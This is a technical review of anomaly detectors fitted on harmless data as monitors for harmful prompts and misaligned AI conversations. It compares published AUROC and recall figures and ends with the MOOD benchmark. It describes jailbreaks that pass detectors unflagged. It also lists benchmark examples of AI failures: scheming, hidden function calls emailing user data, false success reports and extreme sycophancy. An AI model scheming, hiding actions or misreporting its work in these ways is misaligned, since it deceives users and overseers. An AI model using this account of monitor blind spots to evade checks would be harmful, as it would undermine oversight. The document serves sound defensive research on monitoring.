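Language models probably discard less information than a classifier with three categories, because predicting text requires much of it. For familiar kinds of harm, the difference between harmful and harmless inputs usually remains in the activations. Across six language models, Chen and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.97–0.99 for a linear probe trained with labels, compared with 0.76–0.91 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference that is present in the activations if it is confined to a few directions.

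Training a model to recognise harm can remove differences between inputs that would help a detector. Feng and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to the activations of a safety classifier, which worked better than using activations from the model before that training. When they plotted the main directions of variation, conversations like those in the training data lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery, which was not in the training data, fell along the same line, and the detector added relatively little for these conversations. It helped more, in relative terms, with dishonest reports about function calls, which fell well away from the line. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can represent cases similarly when the differences between them did not matter in training.

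Whether a prompt counts as unusual also depends on how unusualness is measured. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a family of jailbreaks that contain strings of improbable text. At a target false positive rate of 1%, a check on text probability caught all of them on three of the four language models. Zhang and colleagues' detector, which scores a prompt based on which stored prompts have the most similar activations, caught at most 0.4% of them on any model.

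### Whether density is the right thing to estimate

Estimating a density in thousands of dimensions long looked hopeless, because the number of examples needed can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues argue that activations have a simpler structure, in which each one combines a small number of concepts, typically about 100 out of 16,384 in some of their models, and neighbouring inputs share many of them. If this holds, the number of examples their kind of detector needs grows in proportion to the number of concepts used by nearby inputs, and only logarithmically with the total number of concepts. Their proof applies to detectors that exploit this local structure, and does not guarantee that a single Gaussian will work.

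Le Lan and Dinh raise a problem that more data cannot solve. Even someone who knew the density exactly could not use it to decide which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f moves a point from x to z = f(x), the new density in one dimension is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Where the function stretches the axis, the same probability covers a longer stretch and the density falls. Where it compresses the axis, the density rises.

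Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Point A is at x = 0.2 and point B is at x = 0.8.

| Coordinate | Slope at A | Slope at B | Density at A | Density at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| z = x² | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| z = x³ | 0.12 | 1.92 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

A is more anomalous than B in the original coordinate. Squaring the coordinate gives every point the same density, and cubing it makes B more anomalous than A. All three coordinates contain the same information about the input, because each can be converted into the others without loss.

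Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the points, there are coordinates in which the density follows that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if harmless activations were perfectly Gaussian, the inputs with the lowest density would not necessarily be the ones people would call unusual.

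The objection applies only partly to a Gaussian detector. Any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes with it. Nonlinear changes do affect the distance, and each layer of a language model transforms the activations nonlinearly. Choosing a layer, or dividing each activation by its length, therefore partly determines which inputs count as unusual. The proofs establish that misleading coordinates exist, but whether a trained model's activations are among them has to be tested on actual prompts.

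Unlike a single density, the ratio of p(x | harmful) to p(x | harmless) stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. But computing the ratio requires some information about how harmful inputs are distributed, which one-class detectors are meant to do without.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates the same gap without changing coordinates. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that correctly places the centre at 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags ordinary values far to the left. A model that places the centre very far to the left fits the ordinary data very poorly but gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible here. If the unusual values were centred on −2 instead,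 that second model's AUROC would be 0.08. The operator cannot tell which error would help without knowing something about the unusual values.

Density can also reflect distinctions irrelevant to the operator's purpose. In another of the paper's examples, the ordinary data consist of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks individual breeds would rate a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat only because there are more dog breeds, which doesn't help detect other species. An assistant's reference set could have the same problem if it contained thousands of varieties of recipe requests but only a few varieties of questions about passwords.

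### Typical sets

Nearly all samples from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions lie about 64 standard deviations from the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to explain why an image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, yet never produced house numbers.

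They proposed checking whether an input belongs to the typical set, which contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average. For a Gaussian with a known covariance, this means flagging x when

½ |D²(x) − d|

is large. This check flags inputs that are unusually close to the mean as well as those that are unusually far away. An operator can add it to a Gaussian detector at almost no cost by setting a lower threshold as well as an upper one.

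With the image model described above, the check flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Batches make the task easier because random variation averages out, but a safeguard usually has to check one prompt at a time. The check also failed completely in some cases. For example, a model trained on pictures of celebrities assigned nearly the same spread of densities to photographs of animals and vehicles as to celebrity pictures, so no density threshold could separate them.

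Researchers disagree about the cause of the original failure. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes it mainly to how the models were trained, and reports that a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the deep models of the time. That is encouraging for the simpler method, but the objection about coordinates would apply even to a perfect model.

Typicality also depends on what one measures. In a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, a point whose coordinates are all 1 is 64 from the mean, which is the typical distance. But the average of its coordinates is 1, which is 64 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. The point at the mean has a typical average but an atypical distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses this contrast to argue that typicality requires the same kind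 of subjective choice as density.

### Replies to the objections

A defender of the method can say that the detector doesn't have to measure harm, as long as its score correlates with harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector flags 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, then about 4% of flagged requests are harmful, nearly 40 times the rate among all requests. This could make the detector valuable for choosing which requests a person reviews. The theoretical objections don't rule this out, because they show only that the correlation isn't guaranteed.

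Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that attacks are unusual by definition. They must instead measure the correlation for each service, which requires harmful examples. The correlation may also weaken over time, because attackers can change their prompts in response to the detector. In the example, 96% of alerts are still false, so blocking every flagged request would mostly affect harmless users.

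The detector can also be combined with other signals. Feng and colleagues use it alongside a safety classifier, which is the most convincing use of the method because each covers cases the other is likely to miss.

However, the detector still cannot protect against familiar-looking harm by itself, and adding a classifier brings back the need for labelled examples. If either one can trigger an alert, the false alarms on unfamiliar harmless requests remain. Requiring both to agree removes many of those false alarms, but the system then misses any new attack that the classifier misses. Combining the two also may not improve detection. In the image experiments of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, adding the Mahalanobis score to a score based on classifier confidence helped on some datasets and gave no clear advantage on others.

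Finally, an operator can review flagged inputs and add the harmless ones to the reference set, which worked well for Swahili text. Because the original reference set is incomplete, some users will get false alarms before the operator corrects it. This approach also depends on people correctly judging which inputs are harmless, so the operator is collecting labels again, although only for flagged inputs.

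Each addition may also make nearby harmful inputs look more familiar. Feng and colleagues' benchmark has no separate set of harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the corrected detector would still flag them. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the reference data of Zhang and colleagues' detector could have large side effects, although they changed its malicious examples, not its harmless ones. Adding examples of one attack raised detection of that attack on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same kind of change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted attack also fell. Operators who update the reference set should therefore retest the detector on all kinds of input, including those the update wasn't meant to affect.

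## How well detectors fitted on harmless data find harmful prompts

Published tests of the Mahalanobis distance on harmful text report AUROCs from 0.22 to 0.94. An AUROC of 0.22 means that harmful prompts usually scored as more ordinary than harmless ones. Both extremes come from the same paper, and two other studies report values in between. Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the data rather than from the detector.

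### Requests for help and attempts to provoke harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), crowdworkers asked Anthropic's language models for help with ordinary text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery or drawing the model into toxic language. Bai and colleagues used the ordinary prompts as the reference set and tested whether the harmful ones scored higher.

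The detector scored one activation per prompt with the simplified relative distance, the variant that subtracts a distance computed without correlations. Detection was better on larger models. The best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of a 64-layer model with 52 billion parameters.

The study does not report recall at a fixed false positive rate. If the harmless and harmful scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean a recall of about 43% at a 5% false positive rate and 19% at 1%. By the same estimate, catching half of the harmful prompts would mean flagging about 7% of harmless ones, although the paper's introduction describes the method as able to reject most strange and harmful requests.

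Bai and colleagues then gave the detector ten harmful prompts, a technique called outlier exposure, and the AUROC rose to 0.94. The detector treats these prompts as an additional class, so a new input's score can depend on how much it resembles them as well as on how far it is from the harmless ones. With ten examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, slightly better than the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

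A simplified case shows why so few examples can help so much. Suppose harmful activations in 4,096 dimensions have the same spread as harmless ones, but their centre lies 11.6 standard deviations away in one direction. This shift raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by about 135 on average, but the distance already varies randomly by about 90 between inputs, so the AUROC is 0.85. The average of ten harmful examples gives a rough estimate of the shift's direction. About three quarters of that estimate's squared length is noise, but ranking inputs by how far they lie along it would still raise the AUROC above 0.999, because the score would include random variation along only one direction instead of 4,096.

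Real harmful prompts don't all deviate in the same direction, which is probably one reason the measured gain was smaller. The ten examples also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the 0.94 applies to known kinds of harm. The relevant figure for a one-class detector is 0.85.

Even the AUROC of 0.85 may partly reflect differences other than harm. The crowdworkers had different instructions for the two kinds of conversation, and in the hostile ones they picked the more harmful of two responses at every turn. If the prompts included earlier turns, the harmful set also contained objectionable text written by the model. But some crowdworkers trying to provoke the model presumably began with innocent questions, which would count as harmful prompts here and lower the AUROC.

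### Activations from the end of a response

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, on six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They saved the activation at the last token of each model's response, from layer 25 in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4, layer 30 in Qwen3 8B and layer 20 in the other three.

The reference set of roughly 206,000 examples combined mathematics problems, programming tasks, general knowledge questions and everyday instructions with the harmless parts of three safety benchmarks. These are BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (harmful requests disguised by eight attack methods). The harmless part of HarmBench consisted of attacks that the model had correctly refused. Chen and colleagues used 80% of the reference set for fitting and kept the rest as harmless test inputs. The harmful test inputs, about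 314,000 per model, came from the same three benchmarks.

Using harmless examples from the test benchmarks prevents a detector from doing well simply by recognising which benchmark an input comes from. But it also means that the reference set covers exactly the kinds of harmless input in the test, which an operator could rarely arrange. The paper doesn't give the number of examples from each source, so a large share of the harmless test inputs may be easy ones, such as arithmetic.

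It is also unclear which data Chen and colleagues used to estimate the covariance matrix. They write in one passage of the appendix that they used the 80% of safe examples, and in another that they took the mean from safe samples and the covariance from "the full training pool". That pool is probably the same safe data. If it included harmful examples, the detector would not strictly be one-class, and the extra variance in harmful directions would probably have lowered its AUROC.

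The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with a linear probe and with the better of Chen and colleagues' two sparse-feature methods, which are explained below. Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks, and recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate.

| Model | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Recall | Sparse features: AUROC | Recall | Probe: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26% | 0.794 | 36% | 0.982 | 88% |
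| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 46% | 0.896 | 69% | 0.993 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 41% | 0.912 | 45% | 0.972 | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 46% | 0.917 | 58% | 0.993 | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42% | 0.919 | 72% | 0.990 | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64% | 0.904 | 64% | 0.983 | 94% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results on the smallest model to the quality of its representations. But the probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that model, which suggests that its activations did differ between harmful and harmless prompts and that the detectors without labels missed the difference.

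### What sparse features add

The alternative methods begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts each activation into a list of 16,384 features, nearly all zero, and then approximately rebuilds the activation from the list. Chen and colleagues trained one on harmless activations from each chat model and sorted the harmless inputs into clusters with similar features.

The simpler method keeps the features that are active most often across the reference set, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. It scores a new input by adding up how much these features differ from their averages in the nearest cluster. The second method, which is the one in the table, learns which features to keep for each cluster. It scores an input by how badly those features reconstruct its activation, so the score is high if the activation contains something that isn't needed to reconstruct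 the cluster's harmless members.

On the five larger models, the average AUROC was 0.904 for the simpler sparse method and 0.909 for the learned one, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. The learned method had a larger advantage in recall. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught an average of 62% of harmful inputs, compared with 48% for the Mahalanobis distance and 47% for the simpler method. However, the mixture of diagonal Gaussians caught 61% using the activations directly, so most of the improvement in recall doesn't require sparse features.

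Chen and colleagues' comparisons only partly support their conclusion that a successful detector has to use the small set of features shared by similar inputs. When they made the simpler method choose its features separately for each cluster, its average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. They also found that harmful and harmless inputs in the same cluster have almost the same active features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. The two groups differ mainly in how strongly those features are active.

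All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC and mention no separate validation data. The Mahalanobis distance has few settings, but the simpler sparse method is very sensitive to its own settings. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, the sparse method's AUROC was 0.383 with 25 features and 0.915 with 200. On Ministral, it was 0.767 with 25 clusters and 0.914 with 50.

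The results were just as sensitive to the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues fixed their layers in advance and later tested others with the simpler method on HarmBench. On Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 but 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.785 at layer 28. Neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vector, so depth is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A more likely cause seems to be that, although they trained a new autoencoder for each layer, they kept the other settings chosen for layer 25. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.963 at layer 12 but only 0.828 at the layer used in the main results.

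An average AUROC can be a poor guide to how well a detector catches a particular attack, as a separate jailbreak test shows. Chen and colleagues used an automated method that adjusts a prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the simpler sparse method flagged none of them at its normal threshold. The attack targeted only the model's refusals and never used the detector's score, so the detector missed these prompts even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a known weakness of fixed defences against attackers who adapt.

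### Harmless inputs from new domains

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when harmless use changes. They added HellaSwag, which contains everyday situations with a choice of endings, and helpful conversations from the data that Bai and colleagues released. Neither collection was in the reference set, and together they have about 54,000 examples. Chen and colleagues kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless inputs.

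| Model | New harmless inputs flagged before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% |

These figures are for the simpler sparse method. On four of the six models, it flagged most of the new harmless inputs, even though they were ordinary English. Before calibration, the method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 when the new inputs were counted as harmless.

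Recall in this test was also far below the average in the main results, although the threshold again flagged 5% of familiar harmless inputs. On Llama 3, recall was 13.7%, compared with 45.7% in the main results, and on both Qwen models it was zero to three decimal places. Much of the gap may be due to weighting, because the main results weight the three benchmarks equally, while this test pools all harmful inputs and so gives larger benchmarks more weight. If so, recall was very poor on some of the largest groups of harmful inputs, which the averages don't show.

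Calibration adjusts the scores in each cluster separately, replacing a score s with

a × s + b

where each cluster has its own a and b. Chen and colleagues learned these numbers from labels for 1% of the harmful inputs (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540), together with half of the held-out familiar examples. A cluster with few labels keeps values close to those fitted to all the data. The slope a can be negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where harmful inputs lie closer to the centre than harmless ones.

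Calibration works because harmful inputs and new harmless inputs fall into different clusters. On every model, half of the harmful inputs fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three others. Calibration can therefore lower the scores of the new harmless inputs without lowering those of most harmful ones. It raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, about as high as the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test.

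After calibration, the detector is no longer one-class, because it has learned from thousands of labelled harmful inputs. The labelled harmless examples also came from the same two collections as the remaining test inputs. The results show that an operator can correct false alarms on a domain after sampling it, but they do not show how the detector would behave on a third, unsampled domain.

This comparison leaves out the Mahalanobis distance. A single Gaussian has no clusters to adjust separately, and applying one positive slope and one offset to every score wouldn't change the ranking. Chen and colleagues also don't report its false alarms on the new domains without calibration, so there is no direct evidence here of how a Gaussian detector would perform on them.

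### Text embeddings

Ganguly and colleagues scored prompts with separate text-embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector and give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Their reference set contained about 40,000 instructions and chat messages. For the Mahalanobis distance, they used an embedding with 1,024 numbers per text.

The highest figure in this literature, an AUROC of 0.944, comes from a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts near the beginning of one paper. Ordinary Euclidean distance reached 0.733 on the same texts. The paper doesn't name the toxic collection or mention holding back any of the safe texts from the fit. If the 10,000 safe texts that were scored were also used to estimate the covariance, their scores would be too low. For exactly Gaussian data of this size, new harmless texts would outscore the fitted ones with an AUROC of about 0.96,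 so the detector could reach 0.944 without responding to toxicity.

The appendix reports much lower values on named test sets. The table below shows the Mahalanobis distance beside Ganguly and colleagues' own method, which compares prompts with their nearest neighbours. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate.

| Test set | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Recall | Neighbour method: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
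| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.2% | 0.958 | 83% |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.3% | 0.608 | 12% |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 1.0% | 0.810 | 42% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 3.8% | 0.862 | 55% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0% | 0.759 | 32% |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0% | 0.580 | 12% |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.726 | 3.5% | 0.994 | 98% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.626 | 4.2% | 0.968 | 83% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe their reported rates as the share of safe prompts flagged, but the numbers fit the other meaning of "false positive rate at 95%", the share of harmful prompts missed. One test had 46 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The recall figures here are therefore 100% minus the reported rates, and they apply at a 5% false positive rate.

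On every test set in the table, the Mahalanobis distance caught less than 5% of harmful prompts while flagging 5% of harmless ones, so flagging prompts at random would have done better. On four of the first six sets, its AUROC was below 0.3, which means harmful requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the reference set than new harmless prompts did. This is probably because many of the harmful requests are short, plainly worded instructions, while the harmless prompts include long and varied messages from real conversations. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.776 on MaliciousInstruct, but an operator would need to test harmful prompts to discover this.

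Related baselines failed in the same way. A mixture of eight Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix had an AUROC within 0.004 of the single Gaussian's on all twelve sets of toxic or harmful prompts. The relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.358 on AdvBench, but this was a poor test of the method. The distance needs classes, and Ganguly and colleagues used a random part of the reference set in place of one, so the score was mostly sampling noise.

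### Scoring a prompt by its neighbours

Ganguly and colleagues' method describes each prompt with four measures of its position among other prompts. A prompt's neighbourhood is the smallest ball around it that contains its k nearest neighbours from its own set, which is either the reference prompts or the prompts being tested. The first two measures are whether the new prompt falls inside any reference prompt's neighbourhood, and how many of these neighbourhoods it falls inside. The other two are whether the new prompt's own neighbourhood contains any reference prompts, and what share of all reference prompts it contains.

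Three embedding models give four measures each, so every prompt becomes a list of 12 numbers. A one-class detector learns which combinations are normal for harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such detectors, a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the harmless examples. The figures in the table are for the support vector machine.

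The method did very well on toxic language and AdvBench but much worse on other harmful requests. On four of the six sets of harmful requests, at least one commercial moderation service or classifier trained on labelled data had a higher AUROC than the better of the method's two versions. On BeaverTails, for example, the mixture version reached 0.728, compared with 0.853 for DuoGuard, a safety classifier with half a billion parameters.

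Two of the four measures depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. In a batch of similar harmful prompts, each prompt's nearest neighbours are very close, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few reference prompts, which makes it look unusual. The same prompt in a batch with a thousand ordinary ones could have a larger neighbourhood and look less unusual. When Ganguly and colleagues used only the two measures that don't depend on the batch, the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval and from 1.1% to 34.9% on XSafety, a multilingual collection of harmful prompts. A service that checks each prompt as it arrives would probably have miss rates closer to the higher figures, unless it stored a suitable batch for comparison.

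They also replaced the round neighbourhoods with ellipsoids based on the covariance of nearby points. Performance fell to about the level of guessing, because a few neighbours provide far too little data to estimate a covariance matrix in so many dimensions.

The neighbour method missed only 2 of 46 prompts from HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful demand as a student's question, such as a request to explain a chemical reaction for a course. Its reference set was 1,250 harmless instructions, and its AUROC was about 0.98. This does not establish that ordinary-looking harmful requests are easy to detect, because the test had no matching set of sincere student questions. All the harmful prompts came from HILL and all the harmless ones from Dolly, so the detector could have separated them by HILL's style. If so, it might also flag an ordinary chemistry student's questions.

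### Why the results differ

Chen et al. and Ganguly et al. both tested the Mahalanobis distance on BeaverTails and HarmBench. Its AUROC in Chen et al. averaged about 0.89 for the five larger models across three benchmarks, including these two. In Ganguly et al., it was 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.42 on HarmBench. Several differences between the studies probably contributed to this gap, but no experiment changes them one at a time.

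One is the representation, because embedding models mainly represent what a text is about, so a request to make a weapon may lie close to a history question about weapons. A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests has to distinguish the two before it responds. Better embeddings help somewhat. The Gaussian mixture's average AUROC on six collections of toxic language rose from 0.66 with the smallest embedding model to 0.71 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.74 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

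Detection performance also depends on where in the text the activations are taken. Chen and colleagues scored completed responses, in which harmful content may be explicit, so their detector had an easier task than one that must classify an ambiguous prompt before the model answers. They also counted refusals of HarmBench attacks as harmless, so the detector could do well on HarmBench partly by distinguishing refusals from other responses.

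The reference sets also differed. Bai and colleagues used prompts from a single source, while Ganguly and colleagues combined several, and a broader mixture can make harmful requests look more ordinary. Ganguly and colleagues' set may also have contained harmful text. Their main description of it lists three collections and rules out harmful examples, but the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's conversation data. Elsewhere, they write that even the preferred responses in that data contain extensive toxic content. If harmful texts of one kind made up 5% of the reference set, then by the earlier limit on contamination, similar texts could gain at most 19 points, which is less than half a standard deviation of the score in 1,024 dimensions.

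Results on OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that language models often refuse by mistake, support the idea that the reference set matters. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detectors to 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested them on 1,500 other harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. The Gaussian mixture, which had closely matched the Mahalanobis distance in other tests, reached an AUROC of 0.753 and caught 31% of toxic prompts at a 5% false positive rate. The same embedding model had given AUROCs below 0.3 on several sets of harmful requests. Its embeddings evidently contain some information about harm that a detector can use when the reference set is similar to the harmless test prompts.

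Finally, the harmful and harmless prompts often differ in ways unrelated to harm, and the effect of such a difference can go in either direction. Suppose 90% of harmful test prompts are short, compared with 30% of harmless ones, and a detector responds only to length. If it gives short prompts higher scores, its AUROC is

(1 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.80

If the detector gives the harmful prompts lower scores, the AUROC is 0.20. Neither value measures how well the detector recognizes harm. The same difference in style could make a detector look good in one study and worse than chance in another.

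Several of Ganguly and colleagues' best results have this problem. The neighbour method reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources. The harmless prompts in those tests came from the general collection, not from the same fields, so a detector that flagged every programming question would also have scored well. In a test on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or was adversarial in style. Flagging a harmless prompt written like an attack therefore counted as a correct detection, although such prompts are needed to measure false alarms.

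When a test removed most of these differences, the detectors failed. Ganguly and colleagues took pairs of responses from Anthropic's conversation data and treated the ones people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two responses in a pair were often almost identical, and every method scored about 0.5. The test was also too strict because a rejected response is only the worse of two and may be harmless. By contrast, when the reference set was mathematics problems and the unusual inputs were about cooking or philosophy, nearly every method was close to perfect.

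### A test that separates harm from style

A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that matches it as closely as possible in topic, wording and length, like the two questions about resetting a laptop password. It would then measure the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. A detector that responds only to topic or length would get about half the pairs right. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% would be clearly better than guessing.

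Both members of each pair should then go through the same jailbreak templates. The table gives invented results for two detectors.

| Prompts | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 1% | 1% |
| Plain harmful | 2% | 30% |
| Harmless in a jailbreak template | 80% | 10% |
| Harmful in a jailbreak template | 82% | 60% |

Most published tests compare only the first and last rows, which makes detector A look better. The other two rows show that A responds almost entirely to the template, while detector B responds to harmful requests with or without the template. A might still be useful on a service whose ordinary users never send anything like the template, but it would miss a harmful request in plain English.

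To find out how much the representation matters, researchers could score the same pairs against the same reference inputs in three ways: from a text embedding, from the chat model's activation at the last prompt token, and from its activation at the last response token. For the response scores, they should report separate results for harmful requests the model answered and those it refused, because refusals are easy to recognise and the refused requests have already failed.

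A second experiment would keep the representation fixed and vary the breadth of the reference set. One version could contain 40,000 prompts from a single service and the other the same number from many sources. Both should exclude the collections that supplied the test pairs. The harmless test inputs should include some from domains missing from the reference set, with false alarms on them reported separately.

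Researchers would need to fix the layer, the amount of shrinkage and the threshold before scoring any harmful prompt. They should also run the test with two simpler detectors, one that uses only prompt length and one that uses only how improbable the text is. If either does about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, the activations add little.

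## Adding the detector to a trained safety classifier

A monitor that adds the scores of a safety classifier and a Gaussian detector might catch more harm than either alone. Feng and colleagues released the fullest test of this idea, the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark, in May 2026.

### Keeping the failures unseen

Feng and colleagues trained their own classifiers on narrow data because off-the-shelf classifiers learn from vast collections of safety data, which probably include most failures a researcher could think of. They trained language models from two families, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. The training data covered general help, sensitive questions and calls to external functions. They then tested the classifiers on seven kinds of failure they had excluded from this data.

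| Failure | Example from the benchmark | Apparent matches in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant answers a question about sabotaging an aircraft, written in a simple letter cipher | 2.9% |
| Dishonest function reports | A call to create a playlist fails, and the assistant announces success | 1.4% |
| Hidden function calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's data to somebody | 0.7% |
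| Insecure code | The assistant's code lets a visitor tamper with a database | 0.6% |
| Scheming | The assistant plans to lead an angry driver into danger, then gives friendly advice | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant showers praise on a user who wants to skip a check on spark plugs | 0.3% |
| Controlling | Asked how to return a purchase without a receipt, the assistant recommends lying and making a scene | 7.8% |

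The last column comes from an audit for leakage. Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each failure and had a language model judge whether sampled conversations fit it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations fit. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. This is plausible for the smaller percentages, but 7.8% is a lot for a failure that is supposed to be new, and the classifier alone already caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations.

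The audit also found that length and reading difficulty overlapped heavily between the training and test sets, so a monitor can't do well just by flagging long conversations. But the sets still differ in format. In the scheming example, the assistant writes out its private reasoning before it replies. A detector could flag that layout whatever the reasoning contained, and the benchmark has no harmless conversations with the same layout to test for this. Its only unusual harmless set is the Swahili one.

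### One score from two

The monitor flags a conversation if this sum exceeds a threshold:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

S_guard is the classifier's score, and S_OOD is the Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fitted only to the safe training conversations. The weight λ is necessary because typical distances ran from 50 to 100, while the classifier's raw outputs were much smaller.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on known kinds of harm at a 1% false positive rate, which gives the detector as much influence as possible within that limit. Choosing λ this way requires labelled harmful conversations, but only of kinds the classifier trained on, so the seven unseen failures are not used. *MOOD Bench*, the software released with the study, includes this kind of weighted combination and simpler ones that take the minimum or mean of several scores.

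The invented scores below show how the rule works. To keep the example small, only the first two rows stand for the held-out harmless conversations, and the threshold is the higher of their scores.

| Conversation | Classifier | Distance | Sum, λ = 0 | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sensitive topic | −2 | 64 | −2 | 10.8 | 30 |
| Harmless, odd wording | −4 | 70 | −4 | 10 | 31 |
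| Known harm, obvious | 3 | 65 | 3 | 16 | 35.5 |
| Known harm, borderline | 0 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| New jailbreak | −3 | 80 | −3 | 13 | 37 |
| Hidden function call | −6 | 68 | −6 | 7.6 | 28 |
| Harmless, in Swahili | −8 | 100 | −8 | 12 | 42 |
| **Threshold** | | | **−2** | **10.8** | **31** |

With λ = 0, the monitor is the classifier alone, which catches both known harms but misses the jailbreak. With λ = 0.2, the monitor catches all three. With λ = 0.5, the borderline known harm falls below the threshold, so of these three values the rule picks 0.2.

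No value of λ would catch the hidden function call, because the classifier rates it very safe and its distance is ordinary. The Swahili conversation can be wrongly flagged even though the classifier rates it safe with more confidence than it has about any other row, because the two scores are added and a large enough distance outweighs any amount of confidence.

### What the detector added

The table below shows recall on Gemma 2 9B at a 1% false positive rate. The last row is calculated from the seven rows for unseen failures.

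| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Dishonest function reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
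| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
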